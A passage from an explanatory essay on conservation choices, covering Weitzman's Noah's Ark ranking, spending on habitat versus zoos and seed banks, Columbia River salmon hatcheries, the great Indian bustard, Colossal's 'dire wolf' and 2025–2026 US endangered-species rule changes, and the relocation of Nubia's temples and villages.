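Conde and colleagues proposed spending $160 million on zoo populations as a backup for $1 billion of habitat protection, which would add about 16 percent to the cost. Some amphibians need the backup because a fungal disease kills them even in well-protected places. If zoos had to replace habitat protection, the $160 million would leave out a great deal of the cost. Funk and colleagues warn that returning animals to the wild can be extremely expensive, since somebody has to manage and monitor the new population for years. The animals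 would also need somewhere to live, and their original site might have been built over by then.

### Weitzman's Noah's Ark ranking

A conservation agency with a fixed budget has to choose among species as well as among methods. Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, compared such an agency to Noah with an ark too small for every animal, and derived a formula for the order in which they should board:

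*R* = (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P* ÷ *C*

The species with the highest *R* gets priority. *D* is distinctiveness, which biologists can measure by how long ago the species split from its nearest living relative. *U* is the species' direct value to people, which may come from being useful, like a goat, or appealing, like a panda. Δ*P* is how much a project would raise the species' chance of survival, and *C* is the project's cost. *D* and *U* have to be on the same scale, so somebody must decide how much usefulness or appeal is worth as much as a million years of separate evolution.

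Here are three invented species.

| Species | *D* | *U* | Δ*P* | *C* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog with no close relatives | 8 | 1 | 0.4 | $2 million | 1.8 |
| Popular bear | 3 | 9 | 0.5 | $8 million | 0.75 |
| Finch with many close relatives | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | $3 million | 0.6 |

With $6 million, the agency should pay for the frog's project in full and spend the remaining $4 million on half of the bear's project, leaving nothing for the finch. The benefit of this spending, (*D* + *U*) × Δ*P*, is 3.6 for the frog and 3 for the bear, or 6.6 in total. If the agency gave each species $2 million instead, the total would be 6.3.

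The best division of a fixed budget is lopsided because the formula assumes that each dollar spent on a given species raises its chance of survival by the same amount. If the first dollar does more good for the frog than for the finch, so does every later dollar until the frog's project is complete. Each species therefore gets full protection or none, except for at most one that gets whatever is left over.

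Shared genes are another reason to concentrate the money. Suppose two bird species have 90 genes in common and 10 each of their own, and both will die out without help. The agency can give one species a 50 percent chance of survival or give each a 25 percent chance. The first option saves 50 genes on average, while the second saves only about 44, because sometimes both species survive and the second adds only its own 10 genes.

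The same reasoning can justify helping a species that is already safe. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman's Noah's Ark Problem* (2019) recounts an example in which one species has a 99 percent chance of survival, another has a 1 percent chance, and the agency can add one percentage point to either. The agency should help the safer one. That species will almost certainly preserve the genes they share anyway, so helping the endangered one protects little beyond its few unique genes.

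Few conservationists would accept that advice, and the assumptions behind it often fail. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, note that for threatened Australian birds, each further reduction in risk costs more as the bird approaches safety. When costs rise like that, an agency may do better to spread its money across species. The formula also ignores how species eat, pollinate and compete with one another, so Courtois and colleagues think it suits gene banks and zoos better than wild habitats. For example, a predator might rank above its prey until the agency accounts for the predator's dependence on that prey. Shamir (2011), in *An Interior Optimal Species Preservation Policy*, found that partial protection can be best when one species depends on another to survive.

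Including cost can greatly change conservation priorities. *The price of conserving avian phylogenetic diversity* ranked 206 birds by how much evolutionary history their recovery was expected to save, and the California condor came 6th. Once cost was included, the condor fell to 125th, while the blue-crowned laughingthrush, a small Chinese songbird, rose from 115th to 12th because it would cost about a thousandth as much to help. Americans funded the condor anyway, which fits the earlier evidence that size and familiarity attract money.

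A fixed budget also favours cheap methods. In the invented example near the start, storage had a *V* of 0.3 and cost 0.5, while habitat had a *V* of 1 and cost 9. A chooser with a concern *w* of 20 that could draw on all its resources would choose habitat. But an agency with only 9 units for many species could either protect one habitat, for a *V* of 1, or freeze 18 species, for a total of 5.4. Two choosers that care equally about animals may therefore choose differently if only one has a fixed budget.

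### What the world spends

Habitat gets far more conservation money than freezers and zoos, which suggests that people do not usually choose the cheapest option. Campaign for Nature's *Highlights and policy implications of new economic report* (2020) puts worldwide spending on protected areas at $24.3 billion a year. That is less than 0.03 percent of the world's economic output and about a third of the $68 billion needed to manage existing reserves effectively.

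Newer figures cover more than reserves. The United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* reports that $220 billion went to "nature-based solutions" in 2023, a category that also includes sustainable farming and wastewater treatment. Governments spent about $82 billion of this on protecting biodiversity and landscapes in their own countries. By the report's count, activities that directly damage nature received $7.3 trillion that year, more than 30 times the $220 billion.

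The figures for ex situ conservation are older and less complete. Funk and colleagues cite a 2011 survey in which the world's zoos and aquariums spent about $350 million a year on conservation projects. This is little more than 1 percent of spending on protected areas, and much of the money supported animals in the wild. The Crop Trust, an international fund for crop collections, has sought an $850 million endowment to support the most important seed banks permanently. At a 4 percent return, that would provide $34 million a year, which is one guide to what seed banks cost. National genebanks and botanic gardens add to this cost, but the Svalbard vault adds very little.

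A more generous count would include the cost of feeding and housing zoo animals. The 2011 survey found that zoos and aquariums receive about 700 million visits a year. If each visit brought in $20, which is only a guess, zoos and aquariums would have $14 billion to spend. If they spent 28.5 percent of that on threatened species, matching those species' share of the animals in British and Irish zoos, the total would be about $4 billion, still only a sixth of what protected areas receive. Most visitors are also paying for a day out, so it is doubtful how much of this money reflects concern for species.

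Societies therefore don't put more money into ex situ conservation than into habitat. But spending is a poor guide to how many species depend on each method, because storage is so cheap. Suppose a country freezes 80 species at a cost of 1 each and protects habitat for 20 others at a cost of 50 each. Habitat gets 93 percent of the money, but four-fifths of the species are in the freezer. The spending figures show that people care enough to pay for more than freezers, but they may be paying for habitat for only a favoured minority of species.

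### Where governments put reserves

A country can also save money on the most expensive option by protecting land that nobody else wants. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff tested for this in 2009 by comparing the protected areas of 147 countries with the rest of each country's land. In most countries, the protected land was higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities. This bias was often stronger in the most strictly protected reserves. Much of this land would probably have stayed wild without protection, since few people want to farm it.

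Cheap reserves often miss the species that most need them. *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* (Venter and colleagues, 2014) found that existing reserves adequately covered only 15 percent of threatened vertebrates. Governments had agreed to protect 17 percent of the world's land by 2020, which required at least another 5.8 million square kilometres, about three-quarters the size of Australia. The researchers compared several ways of choosing this land.

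If each country put its reserves on its cheapest land, few threatened species would gain adequate protection, even if reserves grew to cover 30 percent of all land. Choosing a representative sample of ecosystems would help only slightly more. Choosing land to cover all 4,118 threatened species in the study would cost about $42.5 billion a year in lost farming. *A Recipe for Achieving Aichi*, a commentary on these results, puts this at about 750 percent more than the cheapest plan, which implies that the cheapest plan would cost about $5 billion a year.

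Many plans fall between these two. Venter and colleagues found that governments could protect more threatened species than the cheapest plan would at little extra cost. Naidoo (2006) similarly argues that conservation planners in general can protect the same species for far less money if they take costs into account, because costs vary greatly from place to place. Choosing cheap land is therefore sensible if the threatened species live there, but a government that protects cheap land when they live elsewhere suggests weak concern for them.

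History also explains some of the pattern. People settled the fertile lowlands first, so by the time governments began creating parks, much of the remaining wild land was high, dry or remote. Governments also chose many early parks for their scenery, which favored mountains. But Venter's projections concern land that is still available, and choosing the cheapest of it would also leave most threatened species without adequate protection.

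The claim that people choose the cheapest option is therefore partly right. They spend much more on habitat than on freezers or zoos, but they tend to choose habitat with a low opportunity cost. The invented example treated habitat as a single option, but governments can choose from many habitats, and they often choose one that costs far less and protects fewer of the species they are worried about.

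### Whether richer countries protect costlier land

Rich countries have more money to spend on wildlife, but their land and labour cost more. Funk and colleagues discuss species that each live at a single site. Outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 65 percent of these sites would need less than $1 million a year, compared with 45 percent within it. About 60 percent of the species live outside the OECD, so a rich country that wanted to save as many species as possible would spend much of its money abroad.

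Rich countries do some of this, and more than they used to. The UK government's *Biodiversity Finance Trends Dashboard 2025* shows that funding specifically for biodiversity from richer to poorer countries rose from $7.6 billion in 2019 to $16.8 billion in 2023. The Nature Conservancy puts it at $18.9 billion for 2024. Only a small part goes to reserves. Campaign for Nature's *International Funding for "30x30" Biodiversity Target Remains Billions Short of Global Goals* reports that international support for protected areas in developing countries grew from $396 million in 2014 to just over $1.1 billion in 2024, and estimates that these areas need $6 billion a year by 2030.

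A country's income doesn't reliably predict how much it spends on conservation at home. Eco-Business' *Asia is the world's biggest spender on nature* reports that governments in Asia spent $93 billion on nature-based solutions in 2023, mostly in China, compared with $59 billion in North America and $34 billion in Europe. A ranking that Funk and colleagues cite puts Chile, an OECD member with exceptional wildlife, among the ten countries that most underfund conservation relative to their needs.

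There is less evidence on whether wealth leads countries to protect more valuable land. The United States has sometimes done so at great cost. After the government listed the northern spotted owl as threatened in 1990, logging in the federal forests of the Pacific Northwest fell by more than 80 percent. But when Clinton Jenkins and colleagues mapped the country's reserves in 2015, they found most of the protected land in the West and most of the vulnerable species in the Southeast, where more of the land is private. The government already owned the owl's forests, so it could restrict logging there without buying land.

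## When storage or breeding replaces habitat protection

A zoo may breed frogs as a *backup* in case efforts to protect their wetland fail, or as a *substitute* used to justify the loss of the wetland. The tanks look the same in both cases, but the pessimistic argument depends on substitution.

In the invented example near the start, protecting the habitat costs 9. Leaving captivity aside, a chooser with no freezer protects it if *w* is above 9, while a chooser with a freezer does so only if *w* is above about 12.1. The freezer therefore replaces habitat protection only if *w* is between 9 and about 12.1. A chooser who cares less than that would have given up the habitat anyway, and the freezer at least saves some cells.

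We can't observe a government's *w* directly, so we have to use other evidence. Timing helps a little. If a government decides to drain a wetland and only then starts breeding its frogs, the breeding did not prompt the decision, though it may have reduced opposition. Officials' stated reasons are the ones they want the public to accept, which are not always their real ones. Budgets show whether the money for tanks came out of the money for wetlands. It would be most useful to know what would have happened to the wetland if nobody had been able to keep frogs in tanks, but that is also the hardest evidence to get.

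### Salmon hatcheries on the Columbia River

Salmon hatch in the streams of the Columbia River basin, in the north-west of the United States, then swim to the ocean and return years later to breed. Eighteen dams were built on the Columbia and its largest tributary, the Snake, between 1933 and 1975. They blocked nearly half of the basin's salmon habitat and turned much of the rest into a chain of reservoirs, according to a 2022 investigation by ProPublica and Oregon Public Broadcasting.

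Congress paid for hatcheries to replace the fish that the dams killed. Hatchery workers kill returning adults, mix their eggs and sperm, raise the young in tanks and release them to swim to the sea. At the Carson hatchery in Washington state, a million fertilised eggs yield a few thousand returning adults.

Officials were open about the exchange. In a 1947 memo, the secretary of the interior wrote that the benefits of developing the two rivers were so great that "the present salmon run must be sacrificed". The government had signed treaties in the 1850s that guaranteed the region's tribes their fishing rights, and hatcheries were the best replacement it offered them. Its own biologists had no evidence that hatcheries could make up for the dams. A review in the 1920s had found no sign that earlier hatcheries conserved salmon. Four of the biologists recommended hatcheries anyway, because they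 had seen the plans for the dams and knew that the existing runs could not survive them.

By its own account, the government was therefore using the hatcheries as a substitute, but it probably would have built the dams without them. The memo justified the dams by their benefits to the region, and the dams now meet nearly 40 percent of the region's electricity demand. The hatcheries made the loss easier to defend, especially to the tribes.

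Hatcheries in the Columbia River basin did not make up for lost habitat. By the late 1970s, they were releasing three times as many young salmon as scientists think the wild fish had ever produced, but the number of returning adults kept falling. Nearly 250 million young salmon, most of them from hatcheries, now head for the sea each year, and the share that comes back is less than a fifth of what it was decades ago. Thirteen distinct populations in the basin are threatened or endangered. OPB's *Billions spent on hatcheries, habitat fails to help native Columbia River salmon* (2023) reports that about 1.5 million salmon and steelhead return in a year, against an official goal of 5 million by 2025.

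The hatcheries were also expensive. The federal government spent more than $2.2 billion on them in the 20 years before the 2022 investigation. At the largest cluster of subsidised hatcheries, it paid between $250 and $650 for each salmon that returned. A hatchery looks inexpensive compared with the value of a dam's electricity, but the spending never ends, because the hatchery has to keep producing fish that the river once produced for free.

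Hatchery fish can also harm the wild fish that remain. They compete for food, eat younger fish and spread disease, and crews fishing for hatchery fish catch wild ones too. Interbreeding is also a risk because fish change genetically in hatcheries. Christie, Ford and Blouin (2014), in *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*, combined 51 estimates from four salmon species and found that even hatchery fish with mostly wild parents had, on average, half the reproductive success of wild fish when both bred in the wild.

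Other research is more encouraging. *Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness*, a study of a Chinook salmon population, found no loss of fitness in wild fish that mated with hatchery fish. *A single generation in the wild increases fitness* found that in Oregon's McKenzie River, the wild-born offspring of hatchery Chinook bred as successfully as other wild-born fish, but it cautions against applying this result to other rivers. Much seems to depend on how a hatchery is run, including how often it brings in wild parents.

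Even with hatcheries, government agencies have spent $9 billion on restoring the basin's salmon and steelhead, mainly because the Endangered Species Act requires them to help wild fish recover. Jaeger and Scheuerell (2023), in *Return(s) on investment*, looked for an effect across the whole basin. The adult returns that their model attributed to restoration spending and hatchery releases combined were no higher than hatchery releases alone should have produced at normal survival rates. They therefore could not rule out that the spending had done nothing for wild fish. It may still have slowed their decline, since a warming ocean and other pressures were also harming them. But with the dams still in place, the spending has not restored the wild runs.

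Some of the strongest support for hatcheries now comes from the tribes that lost most when the dams were built, because without hatcheries many of their members would have almost nothing to catch. The Colville Tribes, whose diet was once up to 60 percent salmon, caught less than one fish per person in 2021. In 2015, the National Congress of American Indians called on the government to protect hatchery production and increase it as much as possible, after rules meant to help wild fish limited how many hatchery fish tribes could release.

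### Whether hatchery fish count as salmon

The Endangered Species Act protects a species only after the government lists it as endangered or as threatened, the less serious category. If hatchery fish count towards a population's numbers, a salmon population with few wild fish and millions of hatchery fish may not qualify for listing. Courts have therefore had to decide how far a captive-bred animal can substitute for a wild one, which is close to asking what *V* the law gives it.

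In 1993, the National Marine Fisheries Service decided that hatchery fish could belong to the same population as wild fish, but that it would normally list only the wild ones under the Endangered Species Act. Under this policy, it counted nine hatchery stocks of Oregon coast coho salmon as part of the same population as the wild fish but left them off the list. The Alsea Valley Alliance sued, and in 2001 a federal judge ruled that the Act required the agency to list either all the fish in a population or none of them.

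The agency did not appeal, and it adopted a new policy in 2005. Hatchery fish that belong to a population now share its listing, and officials assess the population as a whole. However, they count hatchery fish only "in the context of their contributions to conserving natural self-sustaining populations". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted this wording when it ruled on the policy in *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn* (2009).

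The change almost immediately affected how the agency classified steelhead in the upper Columbia. The agency had listed them as endangered in 1997, partly because there were so few wild fish compared with hatchery fish. In 2004, it added six hatchery stocks to the population. It then downgraded the steelhead from endangered to threatened, partly because the hatchery fish made the population look safer, even though the wild fish had not changed.

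Both sides sued. Trout Unlimited, a conservation group, argued that the agency should judge the population by its wild fish alone. Builders and other trade groups argued that once hatchery fish were in the population, the agency had to treat them exactly like wild ones. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Decision rendered in hatchery listing policy challenges* (2009), written from the trade groups' side, says the agency was systematically discounting hatchery fish in favour of naturally spawned fish. The appeals court upheld the policy against both challenges.

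Californian irrigators and logging groups asked a judge to remove protection from five wild steelhead populations because hatcheries produced so many fish. Earthjustice's *Federal Court Upholds Protection For California's Wild Steelhead Trout* reports that the judge refused.

American law therefore gives hatchery fish some but not full weight. Many hatcheries mark their young fish by clipping a small fin from the back, and under the 2005 rules people could catch clipped fish from threatened populations but not intact ones. Jim Lichatowich, a salmon scientist, accepts a role for hatcheries but says in Earthjustice's *Judge Upholds Endangered Species Protections for Wild Salmon* that hatchery fish should never be an excuse to protect wild salmon and their habitat less.

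### The great Indian bustard

The great Indian bustard is one of the heaviest flying birds, and fewer than 200 remain, most of them in the Thar Desert of Rajasthan. It sees poorly straight ahead and cannot turn quickly, so it often dies by hitting power lines. The Wildlife Institute of India estimated that power lines in the Thar killed about 18 of its roughly 130 bustards each year. A female usually lays one egg a year, and a bird that breeds so slowly cannot survive those losses for long. The same desert is one of India's best places for solar and wind power, which need more lines.

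*Ark or park*, published by Dolman and colleagues in 2015, examined whether India should breed the birds in captivity, which it began doing four years later. They simulated a programme that would keep 20 breeding females permanently and release the surplus young, using birth and death rates from records of captive and wild populations of large bustards. If the programme performed anywhere within the range of past ones, its captive birds had a 73 to 88 percent chance of dying out within 50 years, depending on how many wild eggs it collected. With above-average performance, the chance was still 23 to 51 percent.

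Only a captive-breeding programme that matched the best on record in every respect could usually release bustards, and those birds survived only if the habitat had become safe. Dolman and colleagues also modelled leaving all the eggs in the wild and phasing in effective protection over ten years. This produced more free-living adults within 35 years than captive breeding did. They concluded that protecting the wild birds quickly gave the species a better chance.

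That advice depends on the birds actually being protected. Leaving eggs in the wild is a poor plan if the chicks grow up and fly into power lines, and the lines have since proved hard to move. In April 2021, after a conservationist sued, India's Supreme Court ordered power companies to bury low-voltage lines in the bustard's range, bury high-voltage lines where feasible, and hang markers on the rest so that birds could see them. The order covered about 99,000 square kilometres.

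The government asked the court to reconsider, arguing that burying high-voltage lines over such a large area was technically impractical and would hold back the renewable energy India had promised to build. In March 2024, the court withdrew the general ban on overhead lines and appointed a committee of experts to balance conservation and renewable energy. In December 2025, it accepted the committee's plan, which protects about 14,000 square kilometres in Rajasthan and 740 in Gujarat, or about 15 percent of the original area. The plan bars new wind turbines and large solar plants there, confines most new overhead lines to set corridors, and requires companies to bury or reroute the most dangerous existing lines.

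The breeding programme has gone better than in the model's pessimistic scenarios. Staff began collecting wild eggs in 2019, and by late 2025 two centres near Jaisalmer held more than 60 birds. The first chick from artificial insemination hatched in 2024. The programme has yet to show that birds raised by people can breed for generations and live in the desert, which is harder than hatching wild eggs.

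The bustards in the breeding centres look more like a backup than a substitute. The court made its strictest order two years after the breeding began, so the breeding did not stop it from protecting the habitat. When it relaxed that order, it cited climate policy and the difficulty of burying cables, which would have been equally strong reasons without a captive flock. Still, a reduced habitat is easier to accept when the species can survive elsewhere, and nobody can say how the judges would have weighed the last wild birds if there had been none in captivity.

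### The "dire wolf" and the American rules of 2025 and 2026

On 7 April 2025, the biotechnology company Colossal announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out about 10,000 years ago. It had made 20 edits across 14 grey wolf genes, using DNA sequences from dire wolf remains. Most experts say that the pups are modified grey wolves. The company's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, later conceded this to *New Scientist*, but continued to call them dire wolves elsewhere.

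Doug Burgum, the American interior secretary, whose department runs the Fish and Wildlife Service, welcomed the news on social media. According to The Daily Beast, he compared the endangered species list to the Hotel California, because species enter it and never leave, and wrote that innovation rather than regulation had made America great. Within two days he was telling people to "pick your favorite species and call up Colossal". PEER, a group that supports government employees who object to environmental policy, says he suggested to his staff that the Endangered Species Act no longer mattered much, since gene editing could bring species back.

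These remarks treat revival as a substitute for habitat protection, which is what worries conservationists. Fourteen months later, the government signed an agreement with the same company, and within another month it had removed several protections for habitat. A fuller list of dates makes it much less likely that the prospect of frozen storage led to these removals than this sequence alone suggests.

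| Date | Storage and revival | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | | First Trump administration cuts automatic protections and gives economic costs more weight |
| 2021 | Colossal founded | |
| October 2023 | Government begins banking cells of listed species with Revive & Restore | Biden administration is reversing many of the 2019–2020 changes |
| 7 April 2025 | "Dire wolf" announcement | Interior Department sends the White House a proposal to weaken the Act |
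| 17 April 2025 | | Government proposes to remove the definition of "harm" |
| November 2025 | | Government proposes four more rule changes |
| May 2026 | | White House is reviewing final versions of three rules, including "harm" |
| 25 June 2026 | Agreement with Colossal | |
| 10 July 2026 | | Government announces the final "harm" rule |
| 17 July 2026 | | Government cancels automatic protections and requires economic analysis of habitat |

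The June 2026 agreement concerns Colossal's BioVault, a planned collection of frozen cells, reproductive tissue and DNA from all roughly 2,300 species that the Act protects. The samples will go into liquid nitrogen in Dallas and elsewhere, and there is no deadline. Ben Lamm, the company's chief executive, told Reuters that they could help manage living populations and allow "future restoration if a species is lost entirely", as the Cyprus Mail (2026) reports. Institutions that provide samples will still own them. Colossal has promised free access to the genetic data, but Phelan notes that it has not said whether it might make money from the frozen material.

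The government described the vault as a backup. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Department of the Interior Announces New Partnership to Advance Conservation* (2026), the agency's director, Brian Nesvik, says the vault will show how storage can "complement existing conservation tools". The agreement commits no federal money, and Colossal expects to spend tens of millions of dollars, so the vault has not directly taken funds from habitat protection.

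The Act forbids anyone to "take" a listed animal, and one meaning of "take" is to harm it. From 1975, regulations defined harm to include serious damage to habitat. A 1981 revision counted such damage only if it actually killed or injured animals, for example by leaving them nowhere to feed or breed. A landowner who felled the trees where a protected owl was nesting could therefore break the law without touching the owl. The new rule, which took effect on 14 September 2026, removed the definition of harm.

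Officials gave mainly legal reasons. The Supreme Court upheld the old definition in 1995 as a reasonable reading of the Act. In a separate 2024 case, it ruled that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because it is reasonable. The Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026) adopts Justice Antonin Scalia's view, from his dissent in the 1995 case, that to "take" an animal means to act directly against it, by killing or capturing it. The notice adds that the Act still protects habitat by barring federal agencies from destroying the "critical" habitat of a listed species and by allowing the government to buy land.

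In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Department of the Interior Restores Clear ESA Enforcement* (2026), Burgum based his argument on cost and property. He said the old rule had turned routine activity into "a regulatory trap" and raised costs for families and businesses. No one in the announcement mentioned frozen cells or revived species.

Critics say the rule ignores the main cause of extinction. The Center for Biological Diversity argues in *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026) that destroying an animal's home obviously harms it, and that the Supreme Court had already accepted this. Opponents had filed three lawsuits by mid-July, according to the National Law Review's *Habitat Modification is No Longer Prohibited "Take" Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026). The remaining protections are weakest on private land, including much of the Southeast,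 where a project may involve no federal agency.

A week after the "harm" announcement, the government cancelled a rule from the 1970s that automatically gave threatened species the same protection as endangered ones. Each newly listed threatened species will now need its own plan, and companies can seek exemptions while officials write it. A second change requires officials to analyse economic effects when deciding which habitat is critical. ABC News' *US cancels automatic protections for imperiled animals as critics warn of extinctions* (2026) reports that the administration had also exempted oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from the Act and added no species to the list since Trump's second term began.

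Some supporters of these changes want more conservation. Jonathan Wood of the Property and Environment Research Center, which had sued to end the automatic protections, argues that landowners have little reason to help a species recover if they face the same restrictions after it improves. Noah Greenwald of the Center for Biological Diversity replies that exempting the industries that destroy a species' habitat will often mean exempting the main threat to it. Both could be right about different species, since ranchers' goodwill greatly affects the survival of ferrets but has little effect on whales.

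The dates count against the idea that revival caused the rollback. The government had already changed the automatic protections and the economic rule in much the same way in 2019 and 2020, before Colossal existed. National Geographic's *What proposed changes to the Endangered Species Act mean for wildlife* (2026) says the November 2025 proposals largely restore those versions. The legal case against the "harm" definition is three decades old. Salon's *Woolly mice and “dire wolves” are a distraction* (2025) points out that the Interior Department sent a proposal to weaken the Act to the White House on the day of the dire wolf announcement, so officials must have drafted it earlier. The final rules were nearly finished when Colossal signed its agreement, since Mondaq lists three of them as already under White House review in the spring.

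Burgum had already courted Colossal as governor of North Dakota, hoping to bring it to his state, according to Public Domain's *Trump's Interior Secretary Has Close Ties To The De-Extinction Company He Promotes*. His faith in reviving extinct species may have made him more comfortable with weaker rules. But the first Trump administration cut protections without him or Colossal, which suggests that the second would have done so too.

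The earlier frozen collection began while the government was strengthening legal protection. In October 2023, the Fish and Wildlife Service and several partners started banking cells from the country's endangered species. Revive & Restore's *New biobanking partnership safeguards the genetic diversity of America's endangered species* (2023) calls this the first systematic programme to do so. It started with 24 species, including the Mexican wolf, according to The Wildlife Society. The same agency has therefore frozen cells under one administration that was adding protections and another that was removing them, and the difference in protection came from politics rather than from storing cells.

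Burgum did publicly use revival as an excuse for weaker regulation, even if it was not the cause. The excuse could matter more later. If a collection covered every listed species, officials could cite it whenever a mine or a road threatened one of them.

### Does the prospect of revival weaken support for protection?

Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the tendency to take more risks when something softens the consequences, as when a driver with good insurance parks carelessly. Many writers have predicted that talk of reviving extinct species will create a moral hazard for conservation. *De-extinction and the risk of moral hazard* (Lean, Latham and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction in an online experiment with 363 Americans.

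Participants read about a construction project that would bring jobs and other benefits but wipe out a species. The species was either the dusky gopher frog, which would lose its last two breeding ponds to a highway, or the salt marsh harvest mouse, which would lose its last habitat to a desalination plant and a data centre for AI. Half the participants read that the developers promised to compensate by protecting other threatened species, and half that they promised to store the animal's DNA and later recreate the species from a related one. Everyone then rated their agreement with several statements.

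| Share who agreed | Frog: protect other species | Frog: recreate it | Mouse: protect other species | Mouse: recreate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's benefits outweigh the extinction | 36% | 37% | 29% | 37% |
| Such compensation can justify causing an extinction | 28% | 29% | 17% | 28% |
| It would make more such projects acceptable | 29% | 20% | 26% | 33% |

Lean and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the promise to recreate the animal on any of these answers. This is limited reassurance, because each group had only about 90 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points, and the answers about the mouse lean towards moral hazard. More importantly, every participant read about a project that offered some compensation. A promise of revival was not clearly a better excuse than a promise to protect other species,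 but the experiment can't show whether either promise makes people readier to accept an extinction than they would be with no promise.

Whether participants believed in revival mattered more than whether the developers promised it. In the revival groups, 52 percent of those who thought scientists could successfully recreate the animal judged the extinction justified, compared with 17 percent of those who doubted it or were unsure. This fits the point that storage can meet a person's concern only as far as that person expects it to work. But it may also be that people who don't mind losing a frog find it convenient to believe that someone can bring it back. Although the dire wolves themselves do no harm, exaggerated claims about them could if belief in revival does change minds.

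Researchers have studied a similar question about *geoengineering*, large-scale technical schemes to cool the planet or remove carbon dioxide from the air. Most of the studies that Lean and colleagues review found that learning about geoengineering did not make people less willing to cut emissions. Some found that it made them more willing, perhaps because they took such drastic measures as a sign that the problem was serious. At least one study found that learning about certain methods of removing carbon dioxide made people less willing.

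Reviving extinct species could also harm living ones by taking money from their conservation, without changing anyone's opinion. The University of Queensland (2017) reports estimates that if the New Zealand government paid to conserve 11 revived species from its existing funds, it would have to give up conserving 31 living ones. If outside donors paid to conserve five revived species in New South Wales, the same money could instead conserve 42 living species there. Storing a frozen sample costs far less than conserving a revived population, so this problem arises only when someone tries to revive a species from the samples.

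The decision to grant permits also rests with officials rather than the public in these surveys. In the American case, officials acted despite many objections, and a bill to write similar changes into the Act itself did not win enough support for a vote in the House of Representatives in April 2026. Officials need an excuse that satisfies their allies, which is easier to find than one that satisfies most voters.

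### When captive animals need a habitat

Captive breeding can also lead to habitat protection, because a programme that plans to release animals needs somewhere for them to live. Black-footed ferrets can live only among prairie dogs, which ranchers and government agencies poisoned for much of the twentieth century because prairie dogs compete with cattle for grass. Since 1991, wildlife agencies have released captive-bred ferrets at about 30 sites in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Few people would have protected prairie dog colonies for the prairie dogs' sake, but at many of these sites staff now dust burrows with insecticide to kill the fleas that carry plague, and some landowners accept payment to leave prairie dogs alone.

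The agencies often had to offer landowners something in return. The Endangered Species Act allows the government to label released animals an "experimental population", with looser rules, so that a rancher does not risk prosecution for harming a ferret by accident. Releasing captive ferrets therefore brought weaker protection to new land. There is still too little of that land, and the wild population has stayed at a few hundred animals, far below the 3,000 breeding adults the recovery plan calls for.

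Brazil's golden lion tamarin, a small orange monkey, did better. From 1984, conservationists released about 150 zoo-born tamarins in the remaining coastal forest near Rio de Janeiro. Many went to private ranches whose owners agreed to keep the trees standing, and some owners later made their forest a permanent reserve. These owners may already have been unusually sympathetic, but the monkeys flown in from foreign zoos gave them a reason to act.

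The Arabian oryx shows how such protection can end. Hunters killed the last wild oryx in 1972, and Oman began releasing zoo-bred animals ten years later. It created a large desert reserve for them, which UNESCO made a World Heritage Site in 1994. Poachers then reduced the herd from about 450 in 1996 to 65 in 2007, and Oman cut the reserve by 90 percent so that companies could look for oil. UNESCO took the reserve off its list, the first time it had removed a site. Oman had kept some oryx in pens, and other countries had their own herds, so the species was in no danger of extinction when it lost the reserve.

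## Monuments, languages and peoples

Governments and charities also preserve temples, languages and ways of life, and they have much the same options as with animals. They can protect a village where it stands, move it, or record it. But unlike animals, villagers can say which of these they would accept, and they have often disagreed with the people funding the work.

### The temples and villages of Nubia

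Nubia is the part of the Nile valley on either side of the border between Egypt and Sudan. In 1960 Egypt began building the Aswan High Dam at its northern end, to control floods, irrigate more land and generate electricity. The reservoir would flood hundreds of kilometres of the valley, including many ancient temples and the homes of about 100,000 people.

UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, organised an international campaign to save the temples. At Abu Simbel, about 800 labourers and 100 technicians spent four years cutting up two temples and rebuilding them on higher ground. This cost $36 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Egypt's ancient temples rescued from the Nile 50 years ago* (2018), and moving the temples on the island of Philae cost more than $30 million. *The World Heritage Convention* puts the cost of the whole campaign at about $80 million and says about 50 countries donated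 half of it. The Austrian Commission for UNESCO's *The Convention* estimates that the total is more than $600 million in today's money.

Aggregate's *The Design of the Nubian Desert*, by the architectural historian Lucia Allais, says planners placed many of the temples in groups beside the new lake, but arranged each group so that visitors would see only one temple at a time. The planners also hid the tourist facilities behind the landscape. Workers moved about two dozen temples. Five went to Western museums in return for donors' help, including the temple of Dendur, now in New York.

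In 1963 and 1964, Egypt moved its Nubians to Kom Ombo, about 50 kilometres north of Aswan. The usual estimate is 50,000 people, but Habbob's *Nubian Architectural and Environmental Features Before and After Displacement* also gives a figure of 100,000, close to the 98,609 residents in the 1960 census. Sudan moved some 54,000 people, according to Global Voices' *Sudan's sunken heritage* (2025), to New Halfa, 600 miles away in the east of the country.

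The Egyptian planners worked from Cairo because the site at Kom Ombo had no roads or water. They designed a few standard houses with different numbers of rooms, and gave each family one that matched its size. Habbob explains that they wanted to treat families equally, but the policy split up relatives. In the old villages, each hamlet had housed an extended family or clan. Abdelsadeq's *Remaking Home After Displacement* describes how women who had spent their social lives within one hamlet now lived among strangers.

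The 39 villages along 320 kilometres of the Nile became 33 villages in a 60-kilometre crescent of desert, away from the river. Many families had no house at first and crowded in with relatives. Abdelsadeq's mother's family waited until 1970. *The Nubians of Egypt* reports that many others moved to other parts of the country.

In Sudan, planners numbered the new villages in a resettlement area instead of naming them. The settlers came from a district free of malaria. Omer (1975), in *The acquisition of disease in a resettlement area in the Sudan*, found that they now faced malaria and were also catching a form of schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, for the first time.

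### What the donors wanted to save

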